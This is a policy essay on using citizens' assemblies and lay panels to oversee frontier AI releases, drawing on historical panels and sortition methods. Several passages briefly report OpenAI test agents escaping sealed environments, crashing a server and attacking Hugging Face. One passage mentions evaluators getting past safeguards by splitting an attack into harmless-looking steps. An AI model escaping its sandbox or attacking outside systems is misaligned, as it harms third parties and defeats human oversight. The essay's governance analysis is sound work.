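Hélène Landemore has contributed to several of these plans, and her designs have changed as she has come to believe time is short. In 2023, Landemore and colleagues proposed that the United Nations commission a global assembly to agree on limits for AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then make policies suited to their own countries. Other groups, including leaders in AI and in participatory democracy, would design and run the process. The governing body would include former members of citizens' assemblies, with a balance between richer and poorer regions.

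In August 2026 Landemore wrote that a process of this kind would still be right if the world had a few years, but that there might not be that much time. She now proposes starting with something faster and adding slower stages as time allows.

In the first stage, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want from AI, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. OpenAI says ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, and Google and Meta claim similar numbers for their assistants. Within months, AI models would condense the answers into a short draft statement of principles that shows where regions disagree. In the second stage, people would deliberate with one another online, in discussions facilitated by AI systems, and correct the draft. In the third, countries would hold local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where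 possible. A final global assembly could then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The first-stage consultation would not be a citizens' assembly, because it would not select participants by lottery, would leave out people who do not use chatbots, and would have participants talk to a machine instead of each other. Landemore concedes that the result would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions instead of discarding them. Those corrections often took more than a century, however, and she wants to start with chatbots because she thinks there may be very little time.

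The same stage would also depend on the companies the process is meant to restrain. Landemore appeals by name to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to make it happen. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. Such models could bias a summary of world opinion without anyone intending it. She suggests having several models work together, so that their disagreements leave a record, but acknowledges that a few companies would still control them. She sees the UN as the natural convener of the final assembly and wants governments to provide money, official standing and a commitment to act on the results.

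Landemore compares the legal force of the finished document to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She also predicts that a country or company that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable arrangements for buying chips. Those penalties would be much stronger than a loss of reputation, but somebody would have to impose them, and the governments and companies that control chips and research are among those the principles are supposed to restrain.

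A month later Landemore and Audrey Tang called for an assembly that would set the pace of frontier AI. They argue that companies and countries would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same, which requires a way to verify a slowdown and a witness that every side finds credible. Embedded evaluators could verify a slowdown, but Landemore and Tang point out that the developers engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival has little reason to be reassured. They therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both frontier developers and national governments.

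This assembly would reassure rivals rather than coerce them, so its influence would depend on whether they believed it. Its independence matters much more here than in the August plan, which begins with the companies' own products, and is also harder to secure. Few institutions could convene a representative sample of humanity without help from governments, and the UN, which Landemore favoured in August, is an organisation of governments.

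### Citizens' assemblies at the United Nations

*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that backers including Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu launched in New York in September 2024. Its first subject was climate change, and it planned to start deliberating on AI in early 2026. Patel directs the assembly and Wilson runs Iswe, a foundation working to establish it, so they are describing their own project. They think earlier efforts involved plenty of experiments in citizen deliberation on AI but little strategy for influencing those who hold power. One of their remedies is "institutional docking", which presumably means attaching an assembly to a body that can act on its conclusions.

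Organisers have considered several forms for such deliberation. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a network of local dialogues that follow a common framework and contribute to a global report, and digital platforms that gather views at scale for industry and policymakers. Another option is an expert group with money to commission deliberation from existing assemblies. It might, for example, pay a standing assembly on climate change to consider the environmental impact of AI. This would avoid the cost of a new institution, but the existing assembly's remit would limit what it could be asked.

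The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. Connected by Data is now its interim secretariat, and about 30 organisations support the campaign, including the Global Citizens' Assembly, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI & Democracy Foundation. Its home page lists no frontier developer among the supporters. In July 2026 the campaign published a white paper and recommended practical steps for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of all 193 UN member states that the General Assembly created in August 2025. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

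Unlike most of the other proposals, the campaign has a specific institution to attach itself to. But One Project notes that the new UN structures do not provide binding democratic governance with citizen participation. If the campaign succeeded, governments would hear from citizens but would still have to reach an agreement before any developer had to change its plans. A community assembly might have more immediate influence over a local question, such as whether to allow a new data centre.

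### Parallel juries and a meta-jury

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could make human labour unnecessary and leave the powerful with little reason to invest in people, much as oil revenue lets some rulers neglect their citizens. They want to strengthen democratic institutions. In response, Vergne says he thinks elections are too slow for this and proposes several panels, chosen by lottery, that would divide the work.

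Each jury would take one part of the problem, such as safety review, economic transition, rights and justice, or the global commons. A meta-jury would settle conflicts between juries, and an open ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert briefing. Members could use AI assistants to translate evidence, find counter-arguments and simulate a policy's effects. The proposal cites ten panels in which EU institutions brought together around 2,000 randomly selected citizens as evidence that people can deliberate across borders.

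A jury that dealt only with safety could build up knowledge that a general assembly would not have time to acquire. Dividing the work among juries would also make disagreements explicit. If a safety jury wanted to delay a model that an economic jury wanted released for its benefits to medicine, the meta-jury would have to choose. But its members would then decide the hardest cases after hearing less of the evidence than either jury below them, unless they repeated much of the work.

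The open ledger is Vergne's main protection against capture, since it would let outsiders see whether companies had dominated the hearings. It would be difficult to apply to safety review, because some test results on biological weapons or hacking could help someone cause harm if they spread. The jury with the most sensitive task would therefore have to keep some hearings off the ledger or do without some evidence. Vergne does not say who would convene the juries or what would oblige anyone to obey them.

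### A citizens' assembly on OpenAI's board

At least one proposal concerns OpenAI specifically. In response to the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas proposed that a citizens' assembly, with members selected from all over the world, replace the company's appointed directors or join them. Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens’ Assembly*, which Landemore wrote with Wilson, summarizes the proposal.

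Landemore and Tasioulas, in *We need to democratize AI*, argue that opponents of Altman's dismissal overcame OpenAI's board so easily partly because the board lacked legitimacy. Four people had made a decision that affected the company and everyone else, and they explained it only vaguely. Landemore and Tasioulas argue that decision-makers should at least have to give reasons. An assembly would normally publish its reasons, and investors might have found it harder to campaign against a body with a claim to represent humanity. But the staff and investors who wanted Altman back would have had the same motive and leverage whoever had dismissed him.

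OpenAI has changed its structure since then. The obvious place for such an assembly today would be the board of the OpenAI Foundation, whose Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Citizens who controlled that committee would have a power that already exists, whereas most of the other proposals need governments to create one. A board of 11 is too small to represent the world's population, so a larger assembly would have to replace or instruct the directors. Existing directors would have to give up some power, or an outside authority would have to make them. Patel and Wilson say that corporate champions are needed for a different reform, which would give workers, shareholders and investors a larger role in AI companies, and this one needs them at least as much.

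### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Convener or host | Members | Subject of decision | Force | Source of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier: constitution council | Not named; CAISI can recall members | 100 Americans, two-year terms | Three acceptable constitutions | Condition of federal contracts | Lottery, though CAISI and industry shape the briefing |
| One Project: GAIA | New international body | Citizens chosen by lottery, at several levels | Goals, red lines and deployment standards | Enforcement mainly by existing governments | Autonomy from any single government |
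| Pull the Plug: binding assemblies | UK government as funder | Citizens chosen by lottery | AI policy | Government promise to implement | Lottery, though the government pays |
| Landemore: three stages | AI companies first, the UN last | Chatbot users, then online participants, then assemblies | Global principles for AI | Moral and reputational | UN as guarantor |
| Landemore and Tang: pace of AI | Independent of developers and national governments | People representing humanity's diversity | Pace of frontier development | Rivals' trust | Separation from developers and governments |
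| Citizens' Track on AI | Civil society groups | Community and global assemblies | Public views on AI | Influence on a UN dialogue | No developers among listed supporters |
| Vergne: parallel juries | Not named | Several juries and a meta-jury | Safety, economy, rights and global commons | Not named | Lottery and open ledger |
| Landemore and Tasioulas: company assembly | OpenAI | People from all over the world | Matters before the board | The board's own powers | Lottery in place of appointment |

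#### Power over individual releases

*The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, an essay on the kind of public deliberation OpenAI has invited, criticizes such exercises for leaving out the question of who decides on the release of new versions. Most proposals from outside the companies leave it out too. Frazier's Council would choose constitutions, GAIA's assemblies would set standards, and Landemore's three stages would produce principles. An assembly on the pace of frontier AI might delay many releases, but it would address the speed of the whole industry.

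The plan for OpenAI's board comes closest to a citizen check on individual releases, because the nonprofit's directors can already stop a model. Vergne does not say whether his safety jury would examine individual models or only set general policy. The assembly that Pull the Plug demands could cover releases if the government included them in its remit.

There is a good argument for having panels set rules rather than decide individual releases. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set bounds in advance within which officials could respond quickly to an emergency. Similarly, a panel could decide what safeguards a dangerous model needs and leave specialists to check whether they are in place. A panel with authority over OpenAI's framework could have demanded the missing safeguards for Critical models long before Astra, without voting on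 Astra itself. But whoever applies a rule can interpret it leniently, and a company under pressure to launch has a strong incentive to do so.

#### Legal force

Vergne does not say whether a panel's decisions would have legal force. The Citizens' Track seeks influence in a forum of governments, so any obligation on a company would have to come from those governments. Pull the Plug specifies that decisions should be binding, but a promise by ministers does not by itself create a duty for a developer. One Project lists many means of enforcement but does not say which government would use which, or what would happen if governments disagreed.

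Landemore's August plan would give citizens' decisions moral rather than legal force. Frazier is the most precise about how a decision would reach a company, and he deliberately lets the company decline it. Citizens who replaced OpenAI's directors would have all the board's powers, but if they only held a minority of seats, the appointed directors could outvote them on each release.

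## Which decisions a panel could take, and in what time

A panel overseeing a frontier developer could do at least five jobs, which differ in how much technical knowledge they require and how soon someone needs an answer.

1. Setting the acceptable level of risk in advance. Before a model exists, members decide how much danger they would accept in return for its benefits. They might consider, for example, how useful a model may be to criminals if it also helps companies find flaws in their own software.
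2. Approving changes to a safety framework. With this power, a panel could have refused to let Anthropic drop its pledge to pause in February 2026.
3. Ruling on one release. Members decide whether a developer may make a particular model available, to whom, and with which safeguards.
4. Responding to an emergency. Someone must decide, often within hours, whether to stop a test or withdraw a model.
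5. Reviewing past conduct. Members might judge, for instance, whether OpenAI should have restarted its tests in July 2026, three days after its agents crashed a server.

Under the proposal in the August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assemblies would set values and review conduct, and officials would handle emergencies within limits that an assembly had set beforehand. According to the essay, questions about shared purposes can wait for an answer, but technical incidents need fast work by specialists. Giving members the details of an incident could also create an information hazard, meaning that true information might help someone cause harm if it spread.

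This leaves out approving changes to a developer's framework and ruling on a single release, both of which matter a great deal to the developer. Both involve values as well as technical judgement. No panel has done either for a frontier model, but lay panels have ruled on other risky technologies, and three of those cases show how such a decision can go.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts: rules for DNA research

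In 1976 Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) graded such laboratories from P1 to P4 by how tightly they contained their organisms, and Harvard wanted a P3. Some Harvard biologists objected that the work was unsafe. In July the city council voted 5–4 to suspend P3 and P4 experiments for three months, according to *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who had raised the alarm. The council later extended the moratorium by another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It also asked for a board to review the risks.

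The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members himself. He told the council in a letter that he had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members (Sullivan, 1976). He had also rejected a board of scientists, because scientists were the people who disagreed about the hazards, and he thought it would be extremely hard to find any who knew the subject but had no settled view of it.

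He appointed nine residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital's board of directors, two physicians (one a specialist in infectious diseases) and a public health nurse. A lottery would rarely produce a group of nine with so much medical training. The board was also not entirely neutral. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of how the Boston area regulated this research, describes one member, the Tufts University academic Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People.

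Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health. The board could request laboratory plans and reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and hire scientific consultants with his approval, but it could only advise the city. According to Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, the members met twice a week for four months, which comes to about 35 meetings. *A Controversy On Tape* describes how they cross-examined experts on both sides, and Scheffler reports that they wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

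In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. The most important, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, was a requirement that P3 experiments use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory, an idea the board had found in a University of Michigan study. The biologist George Wald and the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work, and Meselson thought the precautions strict enough for P4 experiments. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that in February the council rejected the mayor's proposal for a total ban and then unanimously adopted all eight of the board's recommendations. The council also created a five-member committee, which still exists, to oversee the research.

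The board's rules were stricter than the national ones, so it did more than endorse what the scientists had already written. It is much harder to say whether the extra strictness made anyone safer, because Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA research anywhere, including places without the Cambridge rules. The rules do not seem to have driven the industry away, as 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. Scheffler argues that local regulation attracted companies by giving them a stable environment for investment, though Harvard and MIT would have been a strong attraction anyway.

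The board's work was closer to revising a safety framework than to ruling on a release. It started from a text that specialists had written, heard objections to it, and tightened it for a whole class of experiments. A panel on frontier AI would have no common standard to start from, because each developer writes its own framework. The laboratories were all in one city, which could inspect them, whereas a frontier model can reach users around the world on the day of its release. Laboratories can suspend experiments when something goes wrong, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall models that people have downloaded.

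### South Korea: whether to finish two reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The project was already 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion, and his decision to stop it met strong opposition. His government agreed to consult a randomly selected panel. The utility building the reactors suspended work for three months in the meantime, at an expected cost of about $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

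According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, the organising committee surveyed about 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part. From these it drew 500, balanced by gender, age and existing opinion of the project, and 471 of them completed the process. Balancing opinions was sensible because people with strong feelings about nuclear power are probably more willing than others to spend a month on the process.

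The members had 33 days. The committee sent them a 70-page sourcebook with one chapter by supporters of the reactors and one by opponents, and reversed the order of those chapters in half the copies. Specialists checked the numerical claims but not the other arguments. The members watched video lectures from both sides and could question experts throughout. They then met for three days and held four discussions of an hour each, in groups of nine or ten. Afterwards, each member answered a survey individually. They could finish so quickly partly because they did not have to draft a joint report.

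The head of the commission announced on 20 October that 59.5% had voted to resume construction and 40.5% to abandon it (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). But 53.2% also wanted South Korea to use less nuclear power in the long run. Although Moon was free to ignore the result, he accepted it and asked people who had supported his election pledge to do the same (quoted in World Nuclear News, *South Korean president accepts public decision*). He also said that the government would not allow any new reactors.

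Some commentators had complained that stopping work beforehand would push the members towards cancelling the project. Any such effect was too small to change the outcome. Members complained that an hour was too short for groups of nine or ten to discuss anything properly, particularly as each group had to spend part of it agreeing on a question for the experts.

This is the nearest of the three cases to a release decision. The panel had to say yes or no to a specific project on which the developer had already spent a great deal of money, and every week of delay cost more. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?*, an opinion article published before the vote, argued that the choice was political as well as technical, and asked whose values technocrats would apply if they made it alone. However, the nuclear regulator had approved the reactors the year before, so the members could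 concentrate on whether the country wanted them. A panel ruling on an AI model might have no such approval to rely on. The world also had decades of experience with nuclear power, whereas a new model may have abilities that nobody has seen in use. The utility also had no rival that could take its customers during the three months.

### South Australia: whether to store other countries' nuclear waste

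In 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended that South Australia go into business storing high-level nuclear waste from abroad. The state government consulted the public in three stages. First, a jury of 50 people identified the parts of the commission's report that everyone needed to discuss. Officials then held more than 200 public sessions. Finally, a second jury of about 350 people considered under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the idea.

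The second jury met for six days over three weekends in October and November and heard more than 100 witnesses, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. Two-thirds of its members rejected the plan "under any circumstances". The jury's 50-page report raised concerns about safety, the plan's economics, trust, and a lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016).

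The premier, Jay Weatherill, first responded that all community views must be considered, which left him room to continue. The leader of the opposition declared the plan dead within about a week. Weatherill also declared it dead the following year, according to an article reposted by Linksunten Indymedia, an activist website and a weak source for his exact words. The jury had no power to stop the government, so it probably helped to end the plan by making it harder for the opposition to support.

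World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* objected that the jury was not truly random because it was weighted towards people who had opted in. The publication speaks for an industry that wanted the plan to succeed, but the problem does affect any panel whose members can refuse the invitation. The South Korean organisers reduced it by balancing for opinion before they drew the final sample.

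The jury was asked to name any conditions it would require, and most members declined to name any. An authority that asks a panel "with what safeguards, if any, should this model be released?" has to be prepared for the panel to name none and reject the release. Distrust was among the jury's reasons, and an AI panel might also turn down a model because it did not trust the developer. This could be reasonable after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. But then no safeguard the developer offered could change the panel's mind, at least in time for that release.

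South Australia could also refuse the waste with little immediate loss, because nobody had built anything and the waste would stay where it was. But if a panel refuses a release, the developer has already paid for the model, and people who would have benefited from it have to wait.

### Which jobs suit a panel

The South Korean case suggests that the essay limits a panel's work too tightly. Members rated safety as their most important concern, at 6.7 on a seven-point scale, and then a clear majority voted to build the reactors. If the committee had asked only about values, both sides could have claimed the result. An AI panel's statement that safety comes first would be just as open to interpretation, and the developer would interpret it. So a panel that sets the acceptable level of risk needs to specify what would breach it. It might say that a developer may not publicly release a model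 that can break into well-defended networks on its own if outside testers can get around the safeguards within two weeks. Members would need specialists to help them write such a rule, but how long the safeguards should hold is partly a judgement about how much danger to accept.

The Cambridge board is a reason to think that a panel could approve changes to a safety framework. Its members compared a technical text with the alternatives and chose a stricter version, although it took them months and they had more medical knowledge than most people. Time should be less of a problem than with a release, because a developer can usually plan a change to its rules well ahead. To avoid dangerous delays, a developer could be allowed to tighten its framework immediately but need the panel's consent to loosen it. A lot would then depend on who decides whether a change counts as loosening. OpenAI and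 its critics, for example, would probably have disagreed about whether the company was loosening its rules in May 2026, when it published a second framework and left the older one in force.

The essay is right about emergencies. OpenAI's staff had three days between the server crash on 4 July and the restart of the tests. The secretariat could hardly have assembled 100 people in that time, let alone explained the problem to them. A panel could have helped only by setting a rule in advance, for example that any escape from a sealed environment stops the test until an outside evaluator agrees to restart it. That rule would have stopped the tests on 4 July at the latest, before the agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer might object that it would also stop many harmless tests, and a panel would have to decide how many false alarms it would accept.

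There is no such rush when reviewing past conduct, but someone must first establish what happened. In OpenAI's case, that took skilled technical work to find out which staff knew about the earlier escapes and what they did about them. Panel members could then judge whether the staff had behaved acceptably. Hindsight would be a problem, because people who know that a decision ended in an attack tend to think the danger was obvious all along. None of the three panels reviewed anyone's conduct, so the claim that lay people would do it well rests more on argument than on evidence from these cases.

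Whether to allow a single release is the hardest decision to assign to a panel. The South Korean panel shows that several hundred people can reach a clear decision on one large project, but the process took about three months in all, and developers say they work to much shorter deadlines.

### The speed objection

Ovadya and colleagues describe a hypothetical UK assembly with 60 hours of sessions over six full days and four evenings. If one full day fell on every other weekend, with the evenings in between, the sessions would take 11 weeks. Finishing the report would bring the total to about three months.

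On average, developers overtake one another in less than the three months a panel might deliberate. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into an index of how capable AI models are. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead in this index changed hands about every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change almost twice during the deliberation, so a model that was the most capable when a company submitted it might be the third most capable by the time the panel approved its release.

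This somewhat overstates the harm a delay would do. A model can sell well without leading an index, and seven weeks is an average, so some leads lasted longer. A panel could also work while developers test a model and prepare its launch. In Cambridge, the moratorium had very little effect on Harvard because its new laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977. MIT had some laboratories ready to start, so the final 30-day extension did delay its work. Even so, few developers would volunteer for a three-month wait before every release, and a legislature would hesitate to impose one.

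#### Rules set in advance

A panel could take its time setting rules before any model is waiting for release, and specialists would then need only days to check a particular model against them. This is the simplest reply to the objection that panels are too slow, and it fits the essay's view of what assemblies do best.

Rules go out of date. Frazier would let his council's choice of constitutions stand for two years unless a government agency recalled the council early. At the recent rate, the lead in Epoch's index would change about 15 times in that period. A panel might have made OpenAI write its missing safeguards for Critical models sooner, but it could easily have failed to foresee some other problem. Ovadya and colleagues also see rapid change as a reason to be cautious about handing decisions to a panel, though they think repeated or adaptive processes may compensate for it.

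#### A standing panel

A standing panel, a permanent body whose members rotate, would save the time that organisers of a one-off panel spend on recruiting and teaching people. In South Korea, the government set up the organising process on 27 July and the members began work on 13 September. This preparation took seven weeks, longer than the 33 days the members spent on the question. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) similarly reports one month of deliberation in three months of committee work. A standing panel on AI whose members already knew what a capability threshold was could skip most of the preparation.

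A panel's members would have to be available at short notice. Retired people and those with flexible jobs could manage this more easily than nurses on shifts or parents of small children, so the members who attended might be much less representative of the public than those selected. Fixing the possible meeting dates months in advance would help, as would a legal right to time off work like the one many countries give jurors.

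#### A short hold at a capability threshold

A developer could release most models as it does now and wait for a panel's decision only when a model crosses a capability threshold that the panel has chosen in advance. Ovadya and colleagues include something similar near the top of their scale of democratic power, where an authority commits to starting a binding process automatically whenever a given condition is met. They note that such a process can be designed for a recurring kind of urgent decision. For releases, they suggest a weaker arrangement as one possibility, in which the panel's decision takes effect unless the company overrides it through a procedure fixed beforehand.

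The Cambridge board and the South Korean panel both deliberated while the activity they were considering was on hold. The city suspended the experiments and the utility suspended construction. Otherwise, members might have been debating something that had already happened. South Korea kept to its three months, but Cambridge extended its moratorium twice, from three months to six and then by another 30 days. Developers would have good reason to fear that a short hold might be extended in the same way, so it needs an end date that the panel cannot keep postponing.

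### A 14-day hold, day by day

Suppose a standing panel of 100 people has already spent 40 hours learning about frontier AI and has decided that any model able to break into well-defended networks without human help must wait 14 days before release. The panel may extend the hold once, by another 14 days, if it gives a specific reason. These numbers are illustrative, and no developer has agreed to them.

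On day 1, a Monday, a developer's staff find that a new model has crossed the threshold. The company reports this to the panel's secretariat, and the hold begins. The hold covers the public release and any test that would connect the model to outside computers, because the Hugging Face attack began with a test. Staff can keep improving the safeguards and checking the model in isolation.

On day 2 the secretariat calls the members to meet on a weekend they have already kept free. It publicly announces that a hold has begun, without describing what the model can do. The company submits its release plan, covering who would get access, what the safeguards are, and what the company would do if they failed. Outside evaluators spend days 2 to 5 repeating the most important tests and trying to get around the safeguards.

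The members meet all day on days 6 and 7 to hear the company's case for release and the evaluators' findings. They also hear from a hospital that wants to use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems, and from a specialist who thinks criminals would find them first. The evaluators report that the safeguards stop almost all direct requests for an attack, but that a patient user can get one by dividing the work into harmless-looking steps. By Sunday evening the members have a list of questions. Most members want to know how many people could do this and whether the company would notice.

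The company and the evaluators start work on the answers on day 8 and present them on the evening of day 10, a Wednesday. The evaluators think a moderately skilled hacker could do it. The company says it would detect most attempts within a day, which the evaluators consider optimistic.

On day 13 the members compare the plan with the conditions they set before the model existed, and draft a decision in small groups. The company comments on the draft that evening and can point out anything unworkable. On day 14 the members vote. They can allow the release, restrict it, or extend the hold. A large majority decides that the company may give the model to hospitals, utilities and security firms whose identity it has checked, but not to the public until evaluators can no longer get around the safeguards by dividing up an attack.

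On day 15 the panel publishes its decision and reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The company can start the restricted release that day. If the members had extended the hold, it would have ended on day 28, three weeks short of the average time between changes of leader in Epoch's data.

The members have spent 35 hours on this one model, counting eight hours for each full day and three for the evening. That is far less than the Cambridge board's four months. It is also less than the 60 hours of the UK design, but these members already had some background and their question was much narrower. The extension is for difficult cases, in which 35 hours might well be too little. The South Korean members' complaints about hurried discussion suggest that some people would feel unable to judge such cases in that time.

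The delay is not much longer than the ones developers already accept. OpenAI announced new safeguards for GPT-6 Astra on 18 August 2026 and began releasing it 16 days later. A 14-day hold that began with the announcement would have ended two days before the release began. OpenAI might still have lost time if the panel had demanded changes, but that delay would have had a purpose.

It is harder to decide what should happen if the members cannot agree by day 14. If the company may then release the model, it gains from dragging out its answers, but if the hold continues, a minority can block a release indefinitely by refusing to vote for anything. A compromise would be to allow a restricted release at the deadline and keep the public release on hold until day 28, when the hold would end unless a majority had voted for conditions. The company should also lose days for any late answer.

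Because the developer's own tests trigger the hold, the developer could delay them until just before the launch or design them so that the model falls just short of the threshold. Outside evaluators would need the right to run the tests and start the hold themselves. Holds could also become too frequent. Once one company's model can break into well-defended networks, its later models and its rivals' models will soon be able to do the same, and each would trigger another 14-day hold. After a few rounds, the panel should turn its decisions into a general rule for specialists to apply, then raise the threshold to the next ability it has not yet considered. Otherwise, the panel's 100 members, who have other jobs, would spend most of their weekends on release decisions.

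## Choosing the members and setting their terms

Organisers usually choose a panel in two stages. They invite a random sample of the population, then hold a lottery among the people who volunteer. The lottery can use quotas for several traits at once. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-member panel for Wisconsin, whose quotas might require 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, as well as 30 to 36 people with a college degree.

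### Who accepts the invitation

Organisers need a list of people to invite, and countries differ in what lists they have. German municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers there choose towns first, then residents within them. They prefer to deal with few towns, and *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) uses data from Germany's assembly on nutrition to test ways of limiting the number. French organisers dial random telephone numbers instead, as de Azevedo and Gölz note in *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026).

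The People's Panel on AI shows how few people reach the second lottery. Connected by Data set it up in 2023 to follow the public events around the UK's AI Safety Summit. Invitations went to 4,123 people on a list of those who had already agreed to hear about such panels. Of these, 490 (12%) were interested and entered the second lottery, and 11 served. The list probably attracts people with more interest in public affairs than most. Quotas also could not make the panel resemble the country in much detail, because each member made up 9% of it.

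The members wrote recommendations on how to govern AI, and the panel later advised researchers who were reviewing evidence on people's experiences and opinions of AI. The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions* reports that the researchers chose to share their findings as a comic because of the panel's advice. This work was useful, but 11 people recruited in this way would have a weak claim to speak for the public if they delayed a product worth billions.

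Quotas can correct some of this bias if organisers know what to correct for. The South Korean committee balanced its panel by opinion of the reactors. Organisers of an AI panel could similarly ask volunteers how often they use AI and whether they welcome it, then select members so that the mix of answers matches a national survey. Some volunteers might lie to improve their chances, and whether lying helps them depends on how organisers run the lottery.

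### Giving volunteers a fair chance

Suppose a panel of four needs two older and two younger members, and the pool has two older and eight younger volunteers. Both older volunteers are certain to serve, while each younger one has a 25% chance. Without quotas, everyone would have a 40% chance. If organisers settled for one older member, each older volunteer would have a 50% chance and each younger one 37.5%. These chances are much more equal, but the older group would lose half its seats.

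Organisers could meet the quotas and still treat people unfairly, for instance by always choosing the same two younger volunteers. Computer scientists have turned avoiding this into a precise problem. A panel is valid if it has the right number of members and meets every quota. A lottery gives each valid panel *P* a probability *p(P)*, and a volunteer's chance of serving is the sum of *p(P)* over all the panels that include that person. The fair-selection problem is to find the lottery that makes the smallest of these chances as large as possible. In the example, the smallest chance can be raised to 0.25 at most.

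An algorithm called Leximin solves this problem, then raises the next-smallest chance as far as it can, and so on. Some volunteers were almost never selected until Leximin was used, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*. The problem is harder in practice than in the example because each volunteer counts towards several quotas at once. A medium-sized assembly typically has 20 to 30 quotas, and even checking whether a valid panel exists can be very hard for a computer.

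Leximin also gives volunteers a reason to lie. If one of the eight younger volunteers claimed to be older, the pool would appear to contain three older people, and the liar's chance of selection would rise from 0.25 to 0.67. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that volunteers who guess which traits are scarce can sometimes guarantee their own selection by lying. A rule that minimises the highest chance of selection removes most of this incentive, but it often leaves many volunteers with no chance.

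Their compromise, Goldilocks, in its basic form adds two ratios, the highest chance of selection divided by the average and the average divided by the lowest, and looks for the lottery with the smallest total. The example with two older members scores 2.5 + 1.6 = 4.1, and the version with one older member scores about 2.3. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks did nearly as well as Leximin on fairness and nearly as well as the opposite rule at discouraging lies. Discouraging lies matters for an AI panel because a company or campaign group could coach its supporters to claim scarce traits, and organisers can't check a volunteer's opinions against documents as they can age and address.

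The public also needs to be able to see that nobody has rigged the draw. Organisers can publish a numbered list of panels, usually 1,000, with the volunteers' names replaced by codes, and then draw one panel in a live lottery. A volunteer who appears on 250 of the 1,000 panels can see that she has a 25% chance of being chosen. An assembly in Michigan chose its members in such a lottery.

De Azevedo and Gölz point out another weakness of Leximin and its relatives, which choose among only a few panels. In the example, the algorithm could sort the eight younger volunteers into four fixed pairs and pick one pair. Everyone would still have a chance of 0.25, but two people in different pairs could never serve together. De Azevedo and Gölz instead choose at random from all the valid panels, of which the example has 28. This is equivalent to drawing four names repeatedly until a draw meets the quotas,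 but their algorithm takes a shortcut that made it fast enough for 78 of 86 real selection problems. They argue that a less predictable panel is harder to bribe. This helps only until the draw, because a company may then learn who the members are, and the panel needs other protection from that point.

### How many members

Suppose 60% of the public favour releasing a certain model, and organisers could draw members purely at random. The chance that exactly *j* of *n* members favour release is C(*n*, *j*) × 0.6^*j* × 0.4^(*n*−*j*), where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. A panel of 12 lacks a majority for release if six or fewer members favour it, and the chances from zero to six add up to 33%. For a panel of 100, the chances from zero to 50 add up to only 3%.

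| Result when 60% of the public favour release | 12 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| No majority for release | 33% | 3% |
| At least two-thirds for release | 44% | 9% |
| At least two-thirds against release | 6% | Almost 0% |

Requiring a two-thirds majority makes a small panel less likely to impose a minority's view. On a panel of 12, opponents of release would outnumber supporters about 16% of the time but would reach two-thirds only 6% of the time. A panel of 100 hardly needs this protection because it usually reflects the public closely. In this case, that means it would usually fail to reach two-thirds either for or against release. If 75% of the public favoured release, a panel of 100 would reach two-thirds in favour about 97% of the time.

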